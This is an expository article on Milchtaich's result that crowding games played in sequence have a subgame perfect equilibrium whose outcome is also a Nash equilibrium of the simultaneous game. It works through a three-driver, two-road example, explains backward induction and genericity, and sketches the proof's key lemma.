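# Subgame perfect equilibrium in congestion games played in sequence

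## Writing down a game of crowding in which players choose in turn

A congestion game models people choosing among shared facilities, such as roads, queues or machines, when a facility's value to its users depends on how many people use it. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973. In the usual version everyone chooses at once, but people often choose in turn and can see earlier choices, as when a shopper looks at the queues before joining one. The standard prediction for this kind of play is a subgame perfect equilibrium, roughly a set of plans that remains sensible whatever has happened so far. One finds it by working backwards from the last person to choose.

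A description of such a game must specify the players, their options, their payoffs and the order of moves. The first three already define a game, so the order can come later.

### Players, options and payoffs

Each of $n$ players picks exactly one option from the same finite list. If $n_j$ players, including player $i$, pick option $j$, then player $i$ gets the payoff $S_{ij}(n_j)$, which never rises as $n_j$ grows. The list of all the counts, $(n_1, n_2, \ldots)$, is the count vector, called the "congestion vector" in the literature. Igal Milchtaich (1998) named games of this form crowding games in *Crowding Games are Sequentially Solvable*.

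The subscript $j$ lets a motorway differ from a country lane, and the subscript $i$ lets two drivers feel differently about the same traffic on the same road. The notation does not identify the other users. Every player adds exactly one to the count, so a lorry cannot count double. This restriction matters because a game with unequal weights may have no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning one in which no player randomises. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) constructs such a game with three options and three players, of weights 1, 2 and 3.

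Finding equilibria requires only each player's ranking of the payoffs, because a player receives a single payoff and never adds two together. Milchtaich defines most of his examples by inequalities such as $S_{11}(1) > S_{12}(1)$ rather than numbers. The sizes of the payoffs matter when we add them across players to judge how well the group has done.

Crowding games also describe situations other than traffic. Milchtaich's 1996 paper recounts an experiment in which the biologist Milinsky fed six sticklebacks from the two ends of a tank. On average the fish divided themselves in proportion to the food supplied at each end, so that no fish could eat faster by swimming to the other side. A more recent example comes from Colonel Blotto games, in which players spread resources over several battlefields. *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (2026) proves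 that when each player has one indivisible resource and tied players split a battlefield equally, the best replies are exactly those of a crowding game, which the paper calls a "singleton congestion game with player-specific payoff functions".

### Three drivers and two roads

Three drivers each take road A or road B. All three have the same payoffs, so the subscript $i$ can go.

| Users on the road | Payoff to each on A | Payoff to each on B |
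|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose first that they choose simultaneously. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player gains by changing only his or her own choice. Write $\sigma_i$ for the option that player $i$ picks. In a crowding game the choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when

$$S_{i\sigma_i}(n_{\sigma_i}) \ge S_{ij}(n_j + 1) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every option } j.$$

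On the left is what player $i$ gets now. On the right is what player $i$ would get after moving to $j$, and the $+1$ is there because the mover joins the $n_j$ people already on that option. (For $j = \sigma_i$ no move takes place, but the inequality holds anyway, since payoffs never rise with the count.)

With three drivers there are only four possible counts to check.

| Drivers on A, on B | A driver gets | Same driver after switching to B | B driver gets | Same driver after switching to A | Stable? |
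|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 3 | 7 | – | – | no |
| 2, 1 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | yes |
| 1, 2 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 6 | no |
| 0, 3 | – | – | 1 | 9 | no |

The only stable count is two drivers on A and one on B. Each driver on A gets 6 and the driver on B gets 7, but a driver who moved from A to B would get only 4, because road B would then have two users. The $+1$ is easy to forget, and without it the check would compare 6 with 7 instead of with 4 and find no stable count.

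A stable count doesn't specify which driver takes which road, as an equilibrium must. The simultaneous game has three equilibria, AAB, ABA and BAA, where the letters give the roads of drivers 1, 2 and 3 in order. They differ only in which driver takes B and gets 7 instead of 6.

The stable count is unique here because the roads differ. For two queues with identical costs, *A Framework for Exploring Social Interactions in Multiagent Decision-Making for Two-Queue Systems* (2026) proves that a split is an equilibrium if and only if the two counts differ by at most one. Three people could then settle with two in either queue and one in the other.

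### How Rosenthal's games differ

In Rosenthal's congestion games, each player picks a set of resources, such as the stretches of road along a route, and receives the sum of the payoffs from them. The payoff from a resource depends only on how many players use it, so it is the same for every player, and it may rise or fall as that number grows. In a crowding game, payoffs can differ between players, but each player picks only one option, and the payoff from an option never rises as more players choose it. So neither class contains the other, though the two-road game belongs to both.

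The main mathematical difference is the potential. This is a function of everybody's choices that changes, whenever one player switches, by exactly the amount which that player gains or loses. For a crowding game in which all players have the same payoffs, Rosenthal's potential is

$$P = \sum_j \sum_{m=1}^{n_j} S_j(m),$$

which means adding up, for each option, the payoffs at one user, two users and so on up to the actual count. In the two-road game $P$ is 18 with three drivers on A, then 22, 20 and 12 as drivers move over to B one at a time. A driver who leaves B when the count is one on A and two on B goes from 4 to 6, and $P$ goes from 20 to 22. Any set of choices at which $P$ is highest must be an equilibrium, since a profitable switch would push $P$ higher still. All of Rosenthal's games have a potential, and so all of them have an equilibrium in pure strategies.

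Crowding games with player-specific payoffs generally have none. Numbers that fit one of Milchtaich's two-player examples make the reason visible. Player 1 gets 4 from option 1 when alone there and 1 when sharing it, and always gets 3 from option 2 and 2 from option 3. Player 2 has the same payoffs with options 1 and 2 swapped. Start with player 1 on option 3 and player 2 on option 2, and let them take turns to improve:

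- Player 1 moves to option 2 and goes from 2 to 3.
- Player 2, now sharing, moves to option 3 and goes from 1 to 2.
- Player 1 moves to option 1 and goes from 3 to 4.
- Player 2 follows to option 1 and goes from 2 to 3.
- Player 1, now sharing, moves to option 3 and goes from 1 to 2.
- Player 2 moves to option 2 and goes from 3 to 4.

Both are back where they started, after six moves that each made the mover better off. The game therefore has no potential, because a potential would have risen with every move and could not have returned to its initial value. The game still has equilibria, such as the one in which each player is alone on his or her favourite option. Milchtaich proved that every crowding game has at least one equilibrium, but the proof cannot use a potential.

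### Choosing in turn

The drivers now choose in the order 1, 2, 3. Each sees the earlier choices, nobody can change road afterwards, and payoffs still depend on the final number of drivers on each road. This is one sequential version of the simultaneous game. A game with $n$ players has $n!$ sequential versions, one for each order of play, so this game has six. Since the three drivers have identical payoffs, these six differ only in which driver moves first, second and third. When payoffs are player-specific, the order can affect who takes which road in ways that go beyond relabelling the drivers.

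Game theorists draw a sequential game as a tree. It starts at a single point, where driver 1 chooses between two branches, A and B. Each branch leads to a point where driver 2 has the same choice, and each of driver 2's branches leads to a point where driver 3 has it too, so the tree has eight end points. A history is the list of choices up to some point in the tree. A driver still has to move after seven of the histories: the empty one, A, B, AA, AB, BA and BB.

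*Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) defines a strategy as a function that assigns a choice to every history after which the player moves, so it covers situations that may never come up. Driver 1 moves only after the empty history and has 2 strategies. Driver 2's strategy specifies one choice after A and one after B, which gives $2 \times 2 = 4$ strategies. Driver 3's specifies a choice after each of four histories, which gives $2^4 = 16$. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each driver, so there are $2 \times 4 \times 16 = 128$ profiles. A fourth driver would have 256 strategies and bring the total to 32,768.

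The outcome is the list of choices the drivers make. There are eight outcomes, and each results from 16 different profiles. Reading this literature correctly depends largely on distinguishing strategies from outcomes. For example, "Driver 3 takes A" describes part of an outcome, while "Driver 3 takes B after AA and takes A otherwise" is a strategy.

The subgame after a history is the part of the game that remains once that history has occurred. Suppose driver 1 has taken A. Drivers 2 and 3 then face a two-player crowding game in which A gives 6 to one further user or 3 to each of two, while B gives 7 or 4. The payoffs on A are shifted by one user because driver 1 is already there. Each subgame of a sequential crowding game is likewise a smaller sequential crowding game, and it depends on earlier moves only through the number of players on each option. Milchtaich uses this fact throughout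 his proofs. The histories AB and BA therefore leave driver 3 in identical positions, although a strategy specifies a choice after each history and the two choices may differ.

### Empty threats and subgame perfection

A Nash equilibrium of the sequential version is a strategy profile in which no driver gains by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. For example, suppose driver 1 takes A, driver 2 takes A whatever driver 1 did, and driver 3 takes B whatever the others did. The outcome is AAB, with payoffs 6, 6 and 7. This is a Nash equilibrium because driver 1 or driver 2 would get only 4 by switching to B, which driver 3 would also take, and driver 3 already has the best payoff available.

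This equilibrium depends on a threat that driver 3 has no reason to carry out. If driver 1 took B and driver 2 took A, driver 3 would get 4 by following the plan and 6 by joining driver 2 on A, so the other two have no reason to fear the threat. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Léonard Brice, 2025) gives a traffic example of the same fault, in which cars follow a priority rule at a junction, and if any car breaks the rule, all the others stop for good. This is a Nash equilibrium, since nobody wants to cause a permanent standstill, but the other drivers also want to get home, so they have no reason to stop for good.

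A subgame perfect equilibrium is a strategy profile that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. This is stricter than Nash equilibrium because each player's planned choice must be optimal after every history, including those that never occur if everyone follows the plan. In the two-road game, 30 of the 128 strategy profiles are Nash equilibria, but only one is subgame perfect. Its outcome is BAA, so driver 1 gets the better place.

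Osborne offers two reasons to care about the choices players plan for histories that should never happen. Players may occasionally make mistakes, so that every history comes up now and then, or the planned choices may stand for the players' calculations about one another. He finds both strained in some games, especially where a player has to predict the future moves of somebody who has just acted irrationally. I think this problem is less serious in a sequential crowding game, because each player moves only once. Even if driver 1 chooses foolishly, driver 2 doesn't have to predict any further moves by driver 1.

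Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfect equilibrium in 1965, in a German paper whose title David Henderson translates as "An oligopoly model with demand inertia". He first used the word "perfect" for these equilibria. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he described that word as premature and proposed a new concept, because the 1965 definition had not removed every difficulty about parts of a game that play does not reach.

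### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

It is tempting to ask simply whether a subgame perfect equilibrium "is a Nash equilibrium". The question has two meanings, with different answers.

Every subgame perfect equilibrium of the sequential version is also a Nash equilibrium of that version, because the whole game counts as one of its own subgames. In the two-road game, only one of the 30 Nash equilibria is subgame perfect.

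A strategy profile of the sequential game contains seven planned choices, while an equilibrium of the simultaneous game contains three, so the two cannot be compared directly. Instead, we test the outcome of the subgame perfect equilibrium against the condition with the $+1$. BAA satisfies this condition, but subgame perfection does not guarantee that, and in many games the outcome fails the test. Milchtaich and Zalkind, in *Games with Congestion-Averse and Congestion-Seeking Players*, give the textbook example of competing firms, whose equilibrium payoffs when all set their output at once (Cournot competition) differ from those when one firm sets its output first (the Stackelberg model).

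Every equilibrium of the simultaneous game is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium in every sequential version. If all players plan to make their simultaneous equilibrium choices regardless of earlier moves, a player who deviates changes nobody else's choice, so the deviation gains nothing, just as in the simultaneous game. When the order is 1, 2, 3, AAB, ABA and BAA are all equilibrium outcomes in this weak sense. Six of the 30 Nash equilibria lead to AAB, twelve to ABA and twelve to BAA.

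Milchtaich calls a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game a sequential-move equilibrium if it is also the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium for at least one order of moves. He proved that every order of moves in every crowding game yields such an equilibrium, and that some crowding games also have Nash equilibria that no order yields.

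## Solving the game from the last player back

In the two-road game, driver 3 has the easiest problem. The other two have already made their final choices, so driver 3 only has to see which road now gives the higher payoff. Driver 2 must predict driver 3's choice, and driver 1 must predict both later choices. Backward induction first works out what the last mover would do after every possible history, then uses those answers to find the previous player's choices, and continues back to the first mover.

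### The procedure

Apt and Simon, in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, write the procedure as a loop on the game tree:

1. Pick any point whose branches all lead straight to end points.
2. See whose turn it is there, find the branch that pays that player most, and record it as the player's choice at that point.
3. Copy the payoffs from the end of that branch to the point itself and delete all its branches, so that the point becomes an end point.
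4. Repeat until the starting point has become an end point too.

The recorded choices, one for each point, form a subgame perfect equilibrium.

For a crowding game the whole procedure fits in one line. If player $i$ moves after history $h$, the choice is

$$s_i(h) \in \arg\max_j \; S_{ij}\big(n_j(h,j)\big),$$

where $n_j(h,j)$ is the number of players who end up on option $j$ if player $i$ picks it and all later players then make the choices already worked out for them. The symbol $\arg\max$ stands for the set of options with the highest payoff. Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos, in *The Curse of Simultaneity*, give the same recursion for games of any kind in which players move one at a time.

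In the two-road game, each user of road A gets 9 if one player uses it, 6 if two do and 3 if three do. The corresponding payoffs on road B are 7, 4 and 1. The table lists the seven histories in the order the procedure can solve them. Each payoff in the table is the mover's own, and the letters beside it show where play ends.

| History | Mover | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
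| AA | driver 3 | 3 (AAA) | 7 (AAB) | B |
| AB | driver 3 | 6 (ABA) | 4 (ABB) | A |
| BA | driver 3 | 6 (BAA) | 4 (BAB) | A |
| BB | driver 3 | 9 (BBA) | 1 (BBB) | A |
| A | driver 2 | 6 (AAB) | 7 (ABA) | B |
| B | driver 2 | 6 (BAA) | 4 (BBA) | A |
| empty | driver 1 | 6 (ABA) | 7 (BAA) | B |

Driver 3's four rows come from the payoffs of the two roads, and driver 2's rows depend on driver 3's choices. If driver 1 has taken A and driver 2 also takes A, driver 3 will take B and driver 2 will get 6. If driver 2 takes B instead, driver 3 will take A and driver 2 will get 7, alone on B, so driver 2 takes B. If driver 1 has taken B, driver 2 takes A. Driver 3 would stay off B if driver 2 took it, but driver 2 would still share it with driver 1 and get 4.

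Driver 1 then chooses between ABA and BAA, which give driver 1 payoffs of 6 and 7. So driver 1 takes B, the other two take A, and the payoffs are 7, 6 and 6. The full solution is all seven choices in the last column.

All three drivers have the same payoffs, so in each of the six orders the first mover takes B and gets 7, and the other two take A and get 6. The outcome is BAA when driver 1 moves first, ABA when driver 2 does and AAB when driver 3 does. All three equilibria of the simultaneous game are therefore sequential-move equilibria.

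### An equilibrium that does not survive

Suppose the order is still 1, 2, 3 and driver 2 plans to take B whatever driver 1 does. Driver 1 takes A, and driver 3 responds to every history as in the table. The outcome is ABA, with payoffs 6, 7 and 6.

This is a Nash equilibrium. By switching, driver 1 would get only 4 on B, because driver 2 would be there too, driver 2 would get 6 on A, and driver 3 would get 4 on B. But driver 2's threat is not credible, because if driver 1 took B, driver 2 would get 4 by sticking to the plan and 6 by taking A. Driver 1 foresees this and takes B.

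Driver 2 is trying to get the first mover's position without moving first. If driver 2 does move first, ABA is the subgame perfect outcome, and no threat is needed because driver 2 is already on B when driver 1 chooses. Subgame perfection rules out ABA when the drivers move in the order 1, 2, 3.

Of the twelve Nash equilibria that lead to ABA in that order, eight depend on driver 2's threat to follow driver 1 onto B. In the other four, driver 2 would give way, but driver 3 threatens to join driver 1 on B, and would get 4 instead of 6 by doing so. Players have more opportunity to make such threats when they meet repeatedly. In *Dynamic network congestion games*, Bertrand, Markey and colleagues (2020) study games in which all players choose their next stretch of road simultaneously at each step. They point out that Nash equilibria in these games usually rely on everyone else punishing a player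 who deviates, which can also raise the punishers' own costs.

### Why a solution always exists

A finite game in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves has a subgame perfect equilibrium in pure strategies. The proof works back from the last player, by induction on the number of players still to move.

The last player has finitely many options, so at least one has the highest payoff, and picking it is an equilibrium. Suppose that every game with $k$ players left has a subgame perfect equilibrium. In a game with $k+1$ players left, each option of the first mover leads to a game with $k$ players left. Fix a subgame perfect equilibrium in each of these games. The first mover then knows the final payoff from every option and picks one with the highest payoff.

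The last step is to check that no player can gain by deviating. By assumption, no player can do so in any subgame that starts after the first move. In the game as a whole, the first mover has no better option, and a later player's deviation can change the result only within the subgame the first mover chose, where that player cannot gain.

The last step is short because each player in a sequential crowding game moves once. In a game like chess, a player can change several moves together, but Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) prove in *Lecture 15* that in any game of limited length, a player who cannot gain by changing a single choice at any point cannot gain by changing several. Among all the strategies that would improve on the planned one, take one that changes the fewest choices. The last of those changes must, on its own, be an improvement from that point on, because otherwise dropping it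 would leave a profitable strategy with fewer changes. It is therefore enough to check one choice at a time, with all the others fixed. For the two-road game this means seven comparisons, one for each row of the table.

The argument needs a finite game, because a player with infinitely many options may have no best one. For example, a driver who can leave at any time before nine o'clock, and wants to leave as late as possible, has no best departure time. A congestion game has finitely many players and options, so this problem doesn't arise.

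Textbooks often credit the proof to Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1913, and Harold Kuhn. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found no backward induction in Zermelo's paper. Zermelo wanted to know how many moves a player in a winning position needs to force the win. He argued that the player needs no more moves than there are possible positions, since a player who came back to a position could have played the first time as he did the second. Schwalbe and Walker date the first proof by backward induction to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, and the first mention of Zermelo in connection with induction to Kuhn in 1953.

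When two options tie for best, step 2 allows either, and different choices may lead to different solutions. Apt and Simon prove that the solutions reachable this way are exactly the subgame perfect equilibria of the game.

### Generic games

Without ties, there is only one way to run the procedure. A crowding game is generic if no player is ever indifferent between two different options, whatever the numbers of users. In symbols,

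$$S_{ij}(m) \neq S_{ij'}(m') \quad \text{for every player } i, \text{ all options } j \neq j' \text{ and all } m, m' \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n.$$

The two-road game is generic because the payoffs on one road (9, 6 and 3) all differ from those on the other (7, 4 and 1). In a generic game, a single option may still give the same payoff with different numbers of players, as a motorway might when it is empty or nearly empty.

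Every sequential version of a generic crowding game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium. The proof is again by induction. If every game with fewer players left has only one such equilibrium, then each option open to the current mover leads to one final count. The mover compares $S_{ij}(m)$ with $S_{ij'}(m')$ for different options, and these are never equal in a generic game, so one option is strictly best.

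Papers define "no ties" differently, so it matters which definition a theorem assumes. For games in general, Apt and Simon require that whenever a player moves, that player's payoffs differ across all the end points still reachable. The two-road game does not meet this condition, because driver 1 gets 6 in both AAB and ABA. Milchtaich's definition above allows it, because driver 1 is on road A in both outcomes and so never has to choose between them. *The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead* (Groenland and Schäfer, 2018) extends the same idea to Rosenthal's games, where players pick sets of resources. It requires that any two outcomes in which a player picks different sets give that player different costs, even if only some of the players take part.

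Every generic game has a single solution, but so do some games that are not generic. If road B gave each of three users a payoff of 3 instead of 1, it would match road A's payoff for three users, and the game would no longer be generic. But no driver ever chooses between those two situations, and the seven choices would stay the same. If B gave each of two users a payoff of 6 instead of 4, driver 3 would be indifferent between the roads after AB and after BA, and the game would have several solutions.

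### When players choose at the same moment

The existence proof relies on only one player moving at a time, because a single player with a finite list of options always has a best one. If two players move at once, there may be no equilibrium in pure strategies. The standard example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side.

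In *Dynamic Resource Allocation Games*, Avni, Henzinger and Kupferman study congestion games played in phases. Every player picks one resource per phase, so the game lasts one phase if each player needs only one resource. A scheduler assigns the players to turns within the phase, and players who share a turn choose without seeing each other's choices. Backward induction still works if each player has a separate turn, but it can fail if players share turns, even when costs rise in proportion to the number of users.

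In one of their examples, four players each choose one of four resources. The cost to each user of a resource is its number of users multiplied by 4.5 on $a$, 2.5 on $b$, 3 on $c$ and 4 on $d$. Player 1 can use $a$ or $c$, player 2 can use $b$ or $d$, player 3 can use $b$ or $c$, and player 4 can use $c$ or $d$. Players 1 and 2 choose at the same time, then player 3 chooses, then player 4. Backward induction still finds the replies of players 3 and 4, which leaves four cases, one for each pair of choices by players 1 and 2.

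| Players 1, 2 | Replies of 3, 4 | Cost to 1 | Cost to 2 | Who would switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ | $c$, $d$ | 4.5 | 2.5 | player 1 to $c$, to pay 3 |
| $c$, $b$ | $b$, $d$ | 3 | 5 | player 2 to $d$, to pay 4 |
| $c$, $d$ | $b$, $c$ | 6 | 4 | player 1 to $a$, to pay 4.5 |
| $a$, $d$ | $b$, $c$ | 4.5 | 4 | player 2 to $b$, to pay 2.5 |

Each switch leads to the next row, and the last leads back to the first row, so the game has no subgame perfect equilibrium in pure strategies.

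The game lacks a solution only because it mixes simultaneous and sequential play. If all four players chose at once, $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ would be an equilibrium, because player 1 would have to share $c$ with player 3 at a cost of 6. When player 3 chooses later, player 3 responds to player 1's move to $c$ by choosing $b$, and player 1's cost is only 3. If all four chose in turn, there would also be a solution. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4 it is $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$. If player 2 goes before player 1, it is $a$, $d$, $b$, $c$, so changing the order does more than relabel the players. Player 2 is also better off moving after player 1, with a cost of 2.5 rather than 4.

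Randomising restores an equilibrium. If player 1 takes $a$ with probability 2/5 and player 2 takes $b$ with probability 1/2, each does equally well on average with either option, so neither can gain by changing. When players can randomise, a subgame perfect equilibrium exists in every finite game in which everyone sees the moves of each stage once it is over. *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for games with a fixed number of stages by working backwards and applying to each subgame Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

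Avni and colleagues also find that if every player needs one resource and all choose from the same resources at the same costs, a pure subgame perfect equilibrium exists regardless of which players move at the same time. They start from an equilibrium of the simultaneous game and give the lowest-cost places to the players who move earliest. A player who then takes somebody else's place gains nothing, because a later mover takes the vacated place and the two swap costs.

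The two-road game belongs to this safe class, but its solution is no longer unique if drivers 1 and 2 choose at the same time and driver 3 follows. ABA and BAA are then both subgame perfect outcomes, although the game has no ties.

Backward induction also needs a last mover to start from. In *A Network Game of Dynamic Traffic*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2017) model a road network that new drivers may keep entering for ever, with several drivers choosing at the same moment. They still construct a pure subgame perfect equilibrium. They find a driver with a route on which nobody else can overtake, whatever the others do, and fix that route. Then they find the next such driver, given the routes already fixed. This method works because fixed priority rules decide who goes first in each queue.

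### Common mistakes

Many wrong solutions give an outcome, such as BAA, instead of a strategy profile. Suppose driver 1 takes B, driver 2 always takes A and driver 3 plays as in the table. The outcome is BAA and nobody gains by deviating, but the profile is not subgame perfect, because driver 2 should take B if driver 1 takes A, and get 7 instead of 6.

An equally common mistake is to leave out the histories that play never reaches. Under the solution, play passes only through the empty history, B and BA, but driver 1 takes B because of what would happen after A. If driver 3 would answer AB with B, driver 1 could take A and have it alone for 9, and B would be a mistake. Anyone who leaves that entry blank cannot tell whether driver 1 has chosen well. Osborne and Rubinstein caution that, with more than two players, reading such entries as the other players' beliefs assumes that all the others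 believe the same thing.

Backward induction evaluates a choice of $j$ using $n_j(h,j)$, the final number of players on $j$ after everyone else has reacted. It is easy to slip into greedy choice, in which each player picks what is best given the earlier choices alone. The greedy payoff is $S_{ij}(m_j+1)$, where $m_j$ is the number of players already on $j$. The equilibrium test for the simultaneous game uses the final count plus one, because nobody reacts when a player switches to $j$.

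For driver 1, these three calculations give 9, 6 and 3 for road A and 7 each time for road B, so only the greedy driver takes A. Driver 2 then takes B, driver 3 takes A, and driver 1 gets 6 instead of 7. The outcome, ABA, is an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so checking it with the $+1$ condition won't reveal the mistake.

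## Checking the outcome against the game of simultaneous choice

Backward induction solves the sequential game, but the outcome may not be an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. It is one if no player would gain by switching while the others stayed put, counting the $+1$ that the player would add to the load on each newly chosen resource. Groenland and Schäfer call such an outcome stable.

The test compares a player's payoff with $S_{ij}(n_j+1)$. In the sequential game, a player instead compares it with $S_{ij}(n'_j)$, where $n'_j$ is the number of users on $j$ after later players have reacted. The table shows both comparisons for BAA, the solution of the two-road game.

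| Driver | Payoff in BAA | After switching, if the others stay put | After switching, if later drivers react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on B | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 2, on A | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, on A | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The last two columns differ only in driver 1's row. If driver 1 had taken A, driver 2 would have taken B, and driver 1 would have shared A with one other driver instead of two. Driver 2's reaction makes the switch to A more attractive than it is in the test. So a driver who rejects the switch while expecting reactions would also reject it if nobody reacted.

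The check can fail in games where other players' reactions make a switch less attractive, because a player may then stay put only to avoid those reactions. The standard example is the competing firms of the Cournot and Stackelberg models. Osborne (2017), in *ECO316*, solves it for a market in which each firm earns 60 minus the total output on every unit it sells. The leader, which moves first, produces 30 and the follower produces 15, whereas each would produce 20 if they chose simultaneously. The leader earns 450. If the follower were sure to stay at 15, the leader could earn about 506 by cutting its output to 22.5. But the follower would respond to the cut by producing 18.75, and the leader would earn only about 422.

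### The theorem

Milchtaich (1998, Theorem 1) proved that for every crowding game and every order of moves, the sequential version has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium in pure strategies whose outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

He calls a simultaneous game with this property sequentially solvable, so the theorem says, in short, that every crowding game is sequentially solvable. In 1980, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet used the similar term "Stackelberg solvable" for a different property, and neither property implies the other.

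The words "at least one" matter when there are ties, because a game with ties may have several subgame perfect equilibria for the same order, and some of their outcomes may fail the test. A generic game has exactly one for each order, so its outcome must pass. The abstract of an earlier version, *On Backward Induction Paths and Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria of Congestion Games*, refers to "the backward induction path", which is correct only if there is one path.

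### How far one player can change the counts

The proof rests on a lemma about what happens when the first player changes his or her mind. Take a generic crowding game. Let $n_j$ be the final number of users on option $j$ if the first player picks option $x$ and everyone else then plays the subgame perfect choices. Let $n'_j$ be the corresponding number if the first player picks $x'$ instead. Then

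$$n'_j \le n_j + 1 \quad \text{for every option } j,$$

with equality for at most one option, and that option is not $x$.

The total number of players is the same in both cases, so if one option gains a user, another loses one. The two count vectors are therefore either identical or differ by one player moved from one option to another. The first of a thousand drivers may set off a long chain of changed decisions by switching roads, but in the end at most one road has one more driver than it would have had, and at most one has one fewer. Applying the lemma to the opposite switch, from $x'$ to $x$, also shows that the road that loses a driver is never $x'$, the one the first driver moved to.

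We can check all of this by hand in the two-road game because each subgame is a smaller crowding game with its own first mover. The counts come from the seven choices worked out earlier.

| History | Mover | Final counts on A, B if the mover takes A | Final counts if the mover takes B | Effect of switching from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | driver 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | none |
| A | driver 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | none |
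| B | driver 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | one place moves to B |
| AA | driver 3 | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | one place moves to B |
| AB or BA | driver 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | one place moves to B |
| BB | driver 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 3 | one place moves to B |

When driver 3 switches roads, only one car ever moves, because no one chooses after driver 3. A switch by driver 1 doesn't change the number of cars on each road, because driver 2 takes whichever road driver 1 leaves.

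### From the lemma to the theorem

Suppose that the theorem were false for some generic game with the order $1, 2, \ldots, n$. The argument then runs as follows.

1. The subgame perfect outcome $\sigma$ fails the test, so some player $i$ would gain by switching to some option $j$ while the others stay put. In symbols, $S_{ij}(n_j+1) > S_{i\sigma_i}(n_{\sigma_i})$.
2. We may assume that player $i$ moves first. If not, look only at the subgame that starts when player $i$ moves. It is a generic crowding game with player $i$ as its first mover, and the rest of $\sigma$ is its subgame perfect outcome.
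3. Let player $i$ pick $j$ in the sequential game and let the later players react. By the lemma, $j$ ends up with $n'_j \le n_j+1$ users.
4. Payoffs never rise with the number of users, so
$$S_{ij}(n'_j) \ge S_{ij}(n_j+1) > S_{i\sigma_i}(n_{\sigma_i}).$$

So player $i$ would have gained by picking $j$ in the sequential game, even after later players reacted. This contradicts the assumption that $\sigma_i$ was a subgame perfect choice.

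Step 4 is where the proof uses the assumption that players dislike crowding. Milchtaich's theorem does not carry over to games in which players like company, since a low count on $j$ would then be bad for the player who moves there. The theorem needs only the bound $n'_j \le n_j+1$ from the lemma. The other parts are included because the lemma's proof by induction uses them.

### Reaching games with ties

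So far the game has had no ties. Milchtaich extends the result to all crowding games by replacing a game with ties with a generic crowding game whose payoffs are so close that no player's strict preference is reversed. One way to do this is to add a different constant to each option's payoffs, small enough to break the ties without changing any strict preference. The payoffs still never rise with the number of users.

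The new game has one subgame perfect equilibrium for the given order. This is also a subgame perfect equilibrium of the original game, because the new game preserves strict preferences. Any deviation that is profitable in the original game is therefore profitable in the new one too. By the same reasoning, every Nash equilibrium of the new simultaneous game is also a Nash equilibrium of the original simultaneous game. So the original game has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium whose outcome passes the test.

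The two-road game has ties when two drivers sharing road B each get 6 instead of 4. If we subtract 0.1 from every payoff on B, backward induction with the drivers choosing in the order 1, 2, 3 gives BAA. If we add 0.1 instead, it gives ABB, because driver 3 now prefers to share B and driver 1 can count on having A alone. Both outcomes are subgame perfect and pass the test in the game with ties.

Each small change breaks the ties in one particular way. Ties can also be broken in ways that no small change produces, and these can lead to the bad outcomes that "at least one" allows for.

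### Why the lemma holds

The lemma holds with one player. Nobody reacts, so the option the player moves to gains one user and the option the player leaves loses one. Now suppose the lemma holds for every generic crowding game with $n-1$ players, and take a game with $n$ players.

Player 1 switches from $x$ to $x'$. Player 2 responds to $x$ with $y$ and to $x'$ with $y'$. Let $C(x,y)$ be the final counts when the first two players are on $x$ and $y$ and the others then make their subgame perfect choices. We have to compare $C(x,y)$ with $C(x',y')$.

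Later players care only about how many people are on each option, so they would behave the same way if the first two players moved in the opposite order. We can therefore treat the player on $x$ as moving second, which makes them the first mover in a game with $n-1$ players, where the lemma already applies. The lemma then covers any comparison in which only one of the two players changes option, so $C(x,y)$ and $C(x',y)$ differ by at most one place, as do $C(x',y)$ and $C(x',y')$.

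If $y$ and $y'$ are the same option, the proof is finished. If they differ, there are two steps, each of which may move one place, so together they could move two. Milchtaich rules this out by considering what would happen to $y$ if player 2 stayed there after player 1's switch.

In the first case, $y$ would end up with one more user than before, which gives player 2 a reason to leave. Take player 2 out of the game for a moment. Removing a player never makes an option more crowded. (To bring this within the reach of the lemma, Milchtaich adds an option so bad that nobody would choose it, and treats removal as a switch to that option. The bad option then accounts for the only gain that the lemma allows.) With player 1 on $x'$ and player 2 removed, every option has at most as many users as in $C(x,y)$, for these reasons:

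- Options other than $y$ gained nothing from player 1's switch, since $y$ took the only gain, and removing player 2 adds nothing to them.
- For $y$, imagine first that player 2 sits on $x$, the option that player 1 has left. The two players then occupy $x'$ and $x$ instead of $x$ and $y$, as if one of them had moved from $y$ to $x'$. An option that a player leaves never gains users, so $y$ has no more than in $C(x,y)$, and removing player 2 from $x$ does not add any.

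Adding player 2 back on $y'$ raises one count by one and leaves the others unchanged. So $C(x',y')$ exceeds $C(x,y)$ by at most one user, on at most one option.

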